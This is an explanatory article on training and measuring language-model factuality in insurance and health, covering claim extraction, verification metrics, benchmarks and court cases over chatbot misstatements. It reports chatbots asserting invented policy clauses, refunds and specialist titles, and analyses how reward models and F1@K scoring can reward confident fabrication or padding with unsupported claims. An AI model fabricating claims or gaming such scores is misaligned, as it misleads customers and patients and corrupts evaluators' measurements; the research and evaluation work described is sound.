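# Fine-tuning language models for factuality in insurance, health and other specialised domains

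## What it means to train a model to make only supported claims

Fine-tuning for factuality is further training that aims to make a language model make only claims that a body of evidence supports. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Insurers and hospitals use these models to answer questions about cover and to draft medical documents, and consumers ask general chatbots the same questions. The answers often contain statements that have no source, which researchers usually call hallucinations.

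In one hypothetical case, a customer returns from six weeks abroad to find that a pipe has burst, and asks the insurer's chatbot whether the home policy covers the damage. The chatbot replies that the policy covers burst pipes and that, under clause 7.3, the insurer will also pay up to £5,000 towards finding the leak. The policy has no clause 7.3 and does not mention the cost of finding leaks.

A doctor uses a model to draft a discharge summary from the notes on a patient's hospital stay. The notes record that the patient went home on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, but they don't include a dose. The draft gives the dose as 5 mg twice a day.

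Both additions are plausible. Many home policies pay for finding a leak, and 5 mg twice a day is a usual adult dose of apixaban. But doctors prescribe half that dose to some patients who are old, weigh little or have weak kidneys, and this patient may be one of them.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

The first step in checking an answer is to split it into claims. A claim is a single statement of fact that someone can check on its own (papers often call it an "atomic claim" or "atomic fact"). The chatbot's reply contains three: the policy covers burst pipes, clause 7.3 covers the cost of finding the leak, and the limit is £5,000. The evidence source is the material used to check a claim, such as the policy wording for the chatbot or the patient's notes for the discharge summary. In other cases it may be a clinical guideline or the results of a web search.

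Each claim then gets one of three verdicts: supported if the evidence backs it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and uncertain if the evidence does not settle it. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the fact-checking literature, describes the same three classes but calls the last "inconclusive". Refuted and uncertain claims both count as unsupported, though an unsupported claim may still be true. The claim about the 5 mg dose, for example, is uncertain given the notes, but a call to the ward might confirm it.

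This is why factuality and faithfulness are different aims. Factuality is agreement with established knowledge of the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the document supplied. Suppose the chatbot had written only that home insurers commonly pay for finding a leak. That is true of the market, but the policy at hand doesn't support it, and a customer would probably read it as a promise.

Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, found models doing much the same. They set up a fictional insurer with six lines of business and had professional underwriters revise its guidelines. They then gave 13 models from 2025 tools for looking up the guidelines and asked them to advise on applications. When asked to recommend products, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products absent from the guidelines 58 to 66 per cent of the time.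 All the stray products the researchers found were common in the trade, such as inland marine or equipment breakdown cover, but this insurer didn't sell them.

The two aims can lead to opposite judgements of the same answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, call an answer unfaithful if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. They call it factually wrong only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable statement that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but not factually wrong. They had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers to general-knowledge questions by each standard, and compared its judgements with a human annotator's. It rejected 110 answers that the annotator had accepted as correct when told to judge faithfulness,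 and 20 when told to judge factual correctness. They treat the additional rejections under the faithfulness standard as measurement error for general knowledge. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target when an answer should rest on a supplied document, as the insurer's chatbot's answers should.

The word "hallucination" has two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025) traces how it first meant text with no grounding in the input and later came to mean anything factually wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses and classifies content that goes beyond the supplied source under faithfulness, as "context fabrication". So a paper that reports fewer hallucinations may have measured either unsupported text or factual errors.

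### How training can reward confident guessing

The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. The resulting base model writes fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Further training, known as post-training, makes it one. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, building the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days. Fine-tuning for factuality is part of post-training, so it works on a model whose knowledge, right or wrong, is mostly in place.

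Post-training usually has three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate example answers. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the task is still next-token prediction, now on pairs of a prompt and a response.
- **Preference training.** The model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better and one worse, most often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
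- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes answers of its own and receives a score for each, and the training adjusts it towards whatever scored higher. The score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether a sum came out right, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

Errors arise in pre-training even if the text is clean. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model has no basis for telling valid statements from invalid ones, and it produces plausible dates. Under one version of the bound, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should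 get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A patient's dose or the limit in one customer's policy is harder to get right than a birthday, because the private documents that record such facts are normally not in the training text.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model to sound sure. The expert who writes the example answers has the policy open and cites the clause and the sum. A model that imitates those answers learns to answer questions about cover with a clause number and a sum, and it may supply both when it has no basis for either.

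Training on human approval often encourages unsupported claims too. Raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a plausible fabrication can then earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) found that raters also like answers that agree with them. This matters in insurance, where most people who ask whether a burst pipe is covered hope the answer is yes.

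Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns it 0.3 points on average. Declining, which means saying that the model or the evidence cannot settle the question, earns zero, so developers who tune a model for such scores are training it to guess.

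Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training and reinforcement learning have reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so the stages themselves are not necessarily at fault. A lot depends on what is rewarded, because a rater who judges an answer by how it reads cannot tell whether clause 7.3 exists.

### What sets insurance and health questions apart

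Any of thousands of texts can support an answer about the capital of Australia, but an answer about whether a customer's burst pipe is covered has to be supported by the wording of that customer's policy on the day of the loss. Insurance Business' *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice* reports that New Zealand's insurance ombudsman scheme had to remind consumers that their contract matters. A Google AI summary had said that up to 80 to 90 per cent of people who persist with a complaint succeed. The ombudsman called such figures misleading, because the scheme cannot change an outcome when the law or the contract is against the complainant.

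Health is less clear-cut because, although claims about what happened to a patient can be checked against that patient's record, there is often no single authoritative text on what should happen next. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* names healthcare as a field where models must work without one authoritative source. Someone has to choose the evidence source, such as a national guideline or a hospital's own protocol, before anyone can check a claim about treatment.

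Since pre-training cannot supply documents like these, developers rely heavily on retrieval, in which a search finds the relevant documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. Retrieval makes a faithful answer possible but does not guarantee one, as the stray insurance products show. Dsouza and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when the right answer depended on house rules that would surprise an outsider. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from close to 100 per cent on the least surprising tasks to 66 per cent on the most surprising. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 92 to 88 per cent, so better models may be much less affected.

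Conditions and exclusions can reverse an answer. Suppose a customer's policy covers burst pipes but excludes homes left empty for more than 30 days. If the chatbot says the policy covers burst pipes, its answer matches a clause almost word for word but badly misleads a customer who has just returned from six weeks abroad. The insurance benchmark *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language* (2025) lists clause interpretation among the key gaps it found, though models specialised in insurance did well at it and could, for instance, clearly define the scope of a war exclusion. The same problem arises in medicine when a second illness or poor kidney function changes the dose.

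Documents also go out of date. Insurers reissue their policy wordings and medical bodies revise their guidelines, so a new version may refute a claim that the old one supported. Sometimes the older version is the right one to use. In the benchmark by Dsouza and colleagues, the test for whether an applicant counts as a small business used industry codes from 2012. The models had direct access only to the 2022 codes, and had to use two other tables to find the matching 2012 codes.

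### What a wrong claim can cost

A wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone, and one about insurance cover can leave a household to pay for repairs itself. Courts have also begun to hold companies to their chatbots' statements.

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the journey. In the terms used above, the governing document refuted the claim. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal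 rejected both arguments, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not have involved a language model.

In a German case closer to the subject, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments and whose managing directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the ruling. A user had asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the answer was yes. Further questions produced two more specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

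The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on material such as the company's own web texts and FAQs, which both sides agreed contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. If the company is right, accurate documents were not enough to prevent a false claim. The website had at some point advertised the real specialist titles of other doctors on the staff, and the chatbot may have attributed those titles to the directors, but the court did not need to establish the cause.

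The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It rejected the defence that users know AI makes mistakes, and added that health calls for especially strict standards. It also held the ease of the fix against the company. After the complaint, the company had added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. Such a fix works for one foreseeable claim, while training is meant to deal with claims that nobody has listed in advance.

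The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that a German court also held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, and rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. No US court appeared to have decided a similar case by mid-June, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). However, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. None of the three rulings concerned an insurance policy, but there is no obvious reason for courts to treat an insurer's chatbot more leniently.

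### Precision, coverage and the training methods

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Coverage is the share of the facts needed for a full answer that it states. If the chatbot had replied only that the policy covers burst pipes, its precision would have been perfect, but the customer still would not have heard about the 30-day exclusion.

Researchers have tried five main ways to train models to make supported claims. They clean unsupported statements out of the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model has fewer of them to imitate. They build preference pairs in which the preferred answer is the better supported one. They run reinforcement learning with a score from a verifier, a program (usually another language model with search) that judges whether each claim is supported. They train models on questions that come with documents, so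 that the answers keep to those documents. They also train models to decline to answer when neither the evidence nor the model's own knowledge can settle the question.

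## How the factuality of an answer is measured

All five methods require a way to tell a well-supported answer from a poorly supported one, and so does checking whether the training worked. Most researchers use a version of the same procedure. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, look for evidence, give each claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

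Suppose the insurer's chatbot had replied: "Your policy covers burst pipes. It also pays up to £5,000 towards finding the leak." Splitting this reply gives two claims. The "it" in the second is unclear without the first, so the rewriting step changes the claim to "The customer's home policy pays up to £5,000 towards finding a leak." A search then retrieves the closest passages in the policy, and the verifier checks the claim against them. The policy doesn't mention the cost of finding leaks, so the verdict is "uncertain". Only the first of the two claims is supported, so the answer's precision is 0.5.

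A mistake in one step affects the later steps. A true claim looks unsupported if the search misses the relevant clause. If the splitting step skips the sentence about the £5,000, it goes unchecked and precision rises to 1.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The procedure became standard after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested three commercial systems by checking the biographies they wrote of 183 people against Wikipedia. It judged each claim separately, rather than whole sentences as earlier work often had, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A system's FActScore is its precision, the share of claims in an answer that the source supports, averaged over the answers in which it did not decline. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 per cent.

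Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so FActScore also introduced an automatic version, in which a language model splits each biography into individual facts and checks them against retrieved passages. Its estimates of a system's overall score were within 2 per cent of the human ones.

Min and colleagues acknowledge three assumptions behind the score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these. Health advice often doesn't, since guidelines disagree and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong approval date. The score also ignores recall, so a model can raise it by writing less.

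SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check answers on far more topics. It added a step that rewrites vague references and another that filters out claims not worth checking. It also introduced F1@K, a score that accounts for how much an answer covers.

Both tools treat everything in an answer as checkable. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) showed in *VERISCORE* that this led SAFE's extractor to produce claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", and all four counted towards the score. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and the details needed to identify it. Its extractor reads up to three sentences before the one in question and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns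 while extracting claims. Three raters compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

In Song and colleagues' study, people checked 320 claims against search results and found 55 per cent supported, 2.8 per cent contradicted and about 42 per cent inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" group. A low VeriScore may therefore mean mainly that the search found no clear evidence, rather than that the claims are false.

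VeriScore is still in use. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Precision, recall at K and F1

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that are supported. Then:

- Precision: P = S / T
- Recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

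Suppose a patient on apixaban asks which painkillers are safe, and the model's answer contains 12 claims. The guidelines support nine, refute one (that an adult can take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual maximum is 4), and do not settle the other two. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75. If K is 20, recall is 9/20, or 0.45, and F1 is 0.56. If K is 10, the same answer has a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82.

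The choice of K can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model answers the same question with 25 claims, of which 15 are supported:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Longer | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The shorter answer wins at K = 10 and the longer one at K = 20.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to F1@K = 2S / (T + K). Adding one more claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above S / (T + K), half the current score. For the shorter answer at K = 20, that threshold is 28 per cent. A model trained on this score would gain by adding claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported, at least until it had K supported claims.

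Researchers set K in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in each domain. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower and never higher. A median depends on which models are compared, so adding a model can change the others' scores. *FactAlign* (2024) fixes K at 100 and adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to each prompt. F1@K scores from different papers are comparable only if K, the questions and the checking are the same.

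Whatever the value of K, the score doesn't measure whether the supported claims were the ones the patient needed. Nine true statements about the history of apixaban would score as well as nine about painkillers. Researchers can measure coverage directly if they have a complete list of the needed facts, but such lists are expensive to make.

The formulas also give every claim the same weight. The paracetamol error could damage someone's liver, yet it lowers the score exactly as much as an uncertain remark about when the drug came to market. Most measures still don't correct for this, but *VetScore* (2026), a measure for answers to veterinary questions, has annotators rate the potential harm of each claim and weights the score accordingly.

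### Why general extractors fail on medical answers

Medical advice is often conditional. An answer might say that a patient with weak kidneys may need half the usual dose. An extractor designed for biographies can turn this into two claims that the answer doesn't make, "The patient has weak kidneys" and "The patient needs half the usual dose".

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, found this kind of error in practice. They took 300 replies by doctors on a Reddit forum and had a language model expand them with explanations and expressions of sympathy. One of the resulting sentences said that a doctor might suggest a specialist if certain tests were rare, and FActScore's extractor listed "The tests are rare" as a separate claim. It also extracted "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source could confirm, and left advice such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" as an instruction,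 which is hard to check against a textbook.

MedScore is their replacement for the extraction step. The extracting model sees each sentence with the surrounding answer, instructions that deal with each kind of fault, and eight worked examples from medical text. It keeps a condition in the same claim as the advice that depends on it, and rewrites instructions as statements. Huang and colleagues compared it with the two general extractors on the same answers:

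| Extractor | Claims per answer | Valid claims in a hand-checked sample | Share of claims GPT-4o judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 32% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 70% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 82% |

The hand-checked sample covered only three answers, so the middle column is a rough guide. The differences in the last column come from the extractor alone, because the answers and the verifier were the same throughout. VeriScore's figure is high partly because its average excludes the 44 answers, out of 300, in which it found nothing to check. Scores also depended on the evidence source.

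Other medical tools use different methods to keep a claim's condition attached to it. The extraction prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) lists "if X, then Y" statements as a separate category of fact. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group related clauses into "snippets" instead of splitting answers into the smallest possible claims. A snippet might contain a laboratory value and its normal range, or a diagnosis and the findings that support it. Their annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets.

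Each snippet has two labels, one for whether it is correct in general and one for whether it is correct for the patient. The labels differ for 124 snippets (4.9 per cent), mostly in answers about a described patient. More snippets are false in general (13.6 per cent) than for the patient (10.5 per cent), so most of the differences must be statements that are wrong as general rules but right for the patient. A check against a textbook alone would reject these statements and accept the smaller number that are true in general but wrong for the patient. Across three datasets, verifiers that checked snippets found false statements at least as well as those that checked atomic claims, and needed 24 to 73 per cent fewer model calls.

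Iqbal and colleagues also tested a verifier that searches Google and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for up to five rounds. It bases each new query on what it has already found. If the evidence is still insufficient after the last round, it is instructed to prefer abstaining to guessing.

Larger units can hide an unsupported part, though. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that a verifier given a three-part claim can accept the whole because the evidence strongly supports two of the parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same tendency. CREDENCE therefore checks the parts separately. It treats the whole claim as refuted if any part is refuted, uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported only if every part is supported. The MedSNIP annotators likewise kept a false statement separate when true ones surrounded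 it. It is sensible to split a claim when one part can be judged without the other. For example, a dose should stay with the kidney function it depends on but can be separated from the drug's brand name.

### How extraction errors reach the score

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) examines the extraction step by itself. The two Microsoft researchers used 396 answers from the company's Copilot assistant on a wide range of topics. They tested whether each claim follows from the original answer (entailment) and whether the claims together capture the checkable content and leave out the rest (coverage).

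Their third test, for missing context, is the most original. Suppose a text says that John Smith argued for government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find Smith opposing regulation in health care, and the verifier will then reject a claim that was true in its original context. To see how often this happens, the researchers wrote the fullest possible version of each extracted claim, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts.

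They also built an extractor called Claimify, which first removes content that nobody could check, then looks for ambiguous wording, and then splits the sentence. If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it. This happened with at most 5.4 per cent of sentences.

About 99 per cent of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the text, compared with 96.6 per cent for SAFE. Claimify captured 87.6 per cent of the checkable details, SAFE 87.4 per cent and VeriScore only 56.1 per cent. However, SAFE correctly left out only 26.2 per cent of the uncheckable details, compared with 88.8 per cent for Claimify. The comparison used a single dataset and favoured the researchers' own tool, but VeriScore's low coverage is the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in medical answers.

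When the evidence came from Google, missing context changed the verdict on 11.5 per cent of claims even with Claimify, and on 11.9 to 13.0 per cent with the other three extractors. At these rates, one or two verdicts in the 12-claim answer about painkillers would be wrong, and each would change precision by 0.08.

Of Claimify's claims, 6.5 per cent were judged supported when the full version was not, and 5.0 per cent were judged unsupported when the full version was supported. Over thousands of claims these errors largely cancel, so a model's average score can be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. That is tolerable for a benchmark but worse for training, where the verdicts on individual answers determine what is reinforced.

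An omitted claim is harder to deal with, because later steps never receive it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the same problem with evidence, where a verifier can drop or rescue passages that the extractor selected but cannot add one that the extractor missed. This is a good reason to score extraction separately. *EAVer* (2026) does so by matching the extracted claims with an annotated list and penalising both omissions and excessive splitting.

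Some recent audits of claim extraction are more reassuring. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted from answers about people, science and geography. One claim misstated the original and 13 made no sense without context. *VetScore* reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, mostly minor, with a small effect on the final score. Extraction from plain factual prose now seems fairly dependable.

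Extracting claims well does not help much if the evidence is poor. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved the final verdict when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. When the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy, splitting made no difference or made the verdict worse.

### Checking a summary against its source

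The discharge summary from the previous section is a simpler case because the patient's record is the only source of evidence. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks generated clinical text against the patient's electronic record.

The older way to score summaries was to count the words they shared with a reference text written by a person. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such measure, ROUGE-L, as the standard automatic score. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A summary that gives the apixaban dose as 5 mg when the reference has 2.5 mg scores close to the maximum, because nearly every other word matches. Croxford and colleagues conclude that such measures are inadequate for medical text.

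Entailment scorers check whether a statement follows from the source. *FactEHR* (2024) applies this check in both directions to facts extracted from 2,168 clinical notes. It tests whether each extracted fact follows from the note, which detects invented facts, and whether each sentence of the note follows from the extracted facts, which detects omissions.

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the company Vectara, is one of the most widely used scorers. It takes a source and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is consistent with the source. In an example from *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), the source is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and HHEM returns 0.3. The answer may be true, but the source doesn't establish it. HHEM needs no claim extraction or web search, and the open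 version has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it takes very little compute to run.

Vectara uses HHEM to rank language models on a public leaderboard. Each model summarises a set of short articles, and its hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM classifies as inconsistent with their source articles. According to *HalluLens* (2025), many leading models had rates below 5 per cent in December 2024.

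Those rates deserve some caution, because HHEM is too inaccurate to show that a model's true hallucination rate is 3 per cent rather than 6. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them at Vectara, compared HHEM with human labels on four datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so that guessing gives 50 per cent. The open version of HHEM averaged 65.8 per cent, and GPT-4o, the best of the general models they tried, reached 77.4 per cent. HHEM managed only 52.6 per cent on the hardest dataset, FaithBench, partly because its creators had picked articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed.

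A checker may miss a single error in a long and otherwise correct text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore extracts claims first, copying the original wording, and tests each one against the source. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's average only slightly, to 67.1 per cent. They did better with FaithJudge, which also gives the judging model other summaries of the same article with human notes on their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0 per cent. But FaithJudge works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it cannot be used on a new patient's record.

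### Rubrics and verbatim quotes in health

The leading way to test models in health is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one.

Rubrics can miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and inserted a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. When they scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric, the score often did not change. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers and judged in 80.3 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

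A rubric catches a wrong fact if its author thought to ask about it, but nobody can anticipate everything a model might add. Rubrics are therefore closer to a measure of coverage, and measuring precision still requires checking claims one by one. Farrow and colleagues found that fact-checking with retrieval caught some of the errors that rubrics missed, although it also flagged some of the original answers.

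In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether a busy clinician could check an answer on the spot. They gave 14 models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to answer 222 questions and follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote from the guideline.

The scoring works as a funnel. The first check is whether a sentence that makes a claim has a citation. A program then looks for the quoted words in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. Finally, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decides whether the quote supports every point in the sentence. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70. The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

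| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote supports the whole claim | Supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most models can copy a passage accurately, but the passage often doesn't support the whole claim. Usually the claim added a detail that was missing from the passage. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The passage it quoted mentioned the aspirin and the dose but not the 12 weeks.

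The last column shows that many such details were not invented. For claims with only partial support, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections given to the model being tested, and it usually found the missing evidence. Claude Opus 5's main problem was that it quoted too little. Its sentences were also longer than GPT-5.4's, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 at every sentence length. Explicitly prompting models for quotes that covered every point improved most of them but did not close the gap.

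The 37.1 per cent is therefore a stricter measure than precision as defined above, because each whole sentence is judged only against the quote attached to it. The questions were easier than real ones in that the guidelines always contained the answers, because a model had written the questions from them.

### Insurance decisions, rule by rule

An insurance policy is a finite set of written rules, so experts can list in advance the judgements that a decision requires. *InsClaimBench* (2026) does this for insurance claims, meaning requests for payment after a loss. It contains 3,780 cases in motor, property and health insurance, with 86,656 rule judgements, or about 23 per case.

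For each case, a model first judges every applicable rule true or false. In separate requests, it then decides whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what caused the loss, and whether the policy covers it. Finally, it decides whether to pay and how much. Formulas written by experts link these steps and supply the correct answers. Because the list of judgements is fixed, the test avoids the errors that can arise when extracting claims from text. For the same reason, it can't detect an invented clause in a chatbot's free-text reply, so claim checking is still needed alongside it.

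GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of six models on individual rules, at 95.48 per cent, but it got every rule right in only 36.90 per cent of cases. This is close to the rate expected if its mistakes were independent, since 23 independent judgements at that accuracy would all be right about 35 per cent of the time. Four human experts checked about a tenth of the case families without seeing the answers. They were slightly less accurate on individual rules, at 93.99 per cent, but got every rule right in 92.46 per cent of cases. Their mistakes must therefore have fallen in a small number of cases.

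The final decisions were right more often than the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether to pay in 80.05 per cent of cases, but in 48.20 per cent of all cases it reached the right decision despite at least one wrong rule, so a customer who asked it why would often have heard a partly false explanation. The models got both the decision and the amount right in between 47.54 per cent of cases (Qwen3.5-27B) and 73.15 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The experts were right about the decision in 96.79 per cent of cases and about the amount in 96.32 per cent.

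The benchmark also contains pairs of cases that differ in only a few facts, as two versions of the burst pipe case would if the customer had been away for two weeks in one and six in the other. Where the change should have reversed a judgement about eligibility, cause or coverage, models that had judged the original case correctly got the new one wrong 29 to 40 per cent of the time.

A language model wrote all the case files from rules that experts had helped to extract. Real files are messier, with missing and conflicting evidence. Using a different model to write the files changed the accuracy of payment decisions by little more than one percentage point. In property insurance, one of the most persistent errors was misjudging whether a contractual exclusion applied to an expense, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 44 per cent of the relevant cases.

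## Unsupported content in training examples and how it is removed

Developers can check training data the same way they check a model's answers, by splitting each example answer into claims and looking for evidence for each one. If the example answers often contain details that aren't in the input, a model trained on them learns to add such details too.

An entirely true example can also do harm if it states a fact the model never learned in pre-training. Such unfamiliar facts are the bigger concern when a model answers from memory, while unsupported details are the bigger concern when it works from documents.

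### Kinds of unsupported content

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines eleven labels for errors in medical text. Nine are for content that the notes don't support: conditions, procedures, medicines, times, places, numbers, names, words or phrases that fit none of these, and a last-resort "other". The remaining two are for statements that contradict the notes and statements that contradict general medical knowledge.

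Insurance answers go wrong in much the same ways. Most of the health examples below come from that labelling protocol, and the insurance examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | Health example | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition or damage | A broken collarbone that the notes don't mention | Mould that the loss adjuster's report doesn't mention |
| Procedure | A filter placed in a vein, with no such operation on record | A plumber's inspection that is not on file |
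| Medicine or product | Antibiotics, when the notes record only blood thinners | Equipment breakdown cover, which the insurer doesn't sell |
| Time | Six weeks in a sling, when the notes give no duration | A 14-day deadline for reporting leaks that the policy doesn't set |
| Place | Admission to acute surgery, when the notes name no ward | Cover for a garage that the policy doesn't mention |
| Number | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the notes give no rate | A £5,000 limit on the cost of finding a leak |
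| Qualifier | "Mild" pneumonia, when the notes record only pneumonia | "Minor" water damage, when the report records only water damage |
| Contradiction | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the notes give 40 | An allowance of 60 days' absence, when the policy allows 30 |
| Lost condition | Half the usual dose of apixaban for everyone, when only some patients need it | Cover for burst pipes, with no mention of the exclusion for empty homes |

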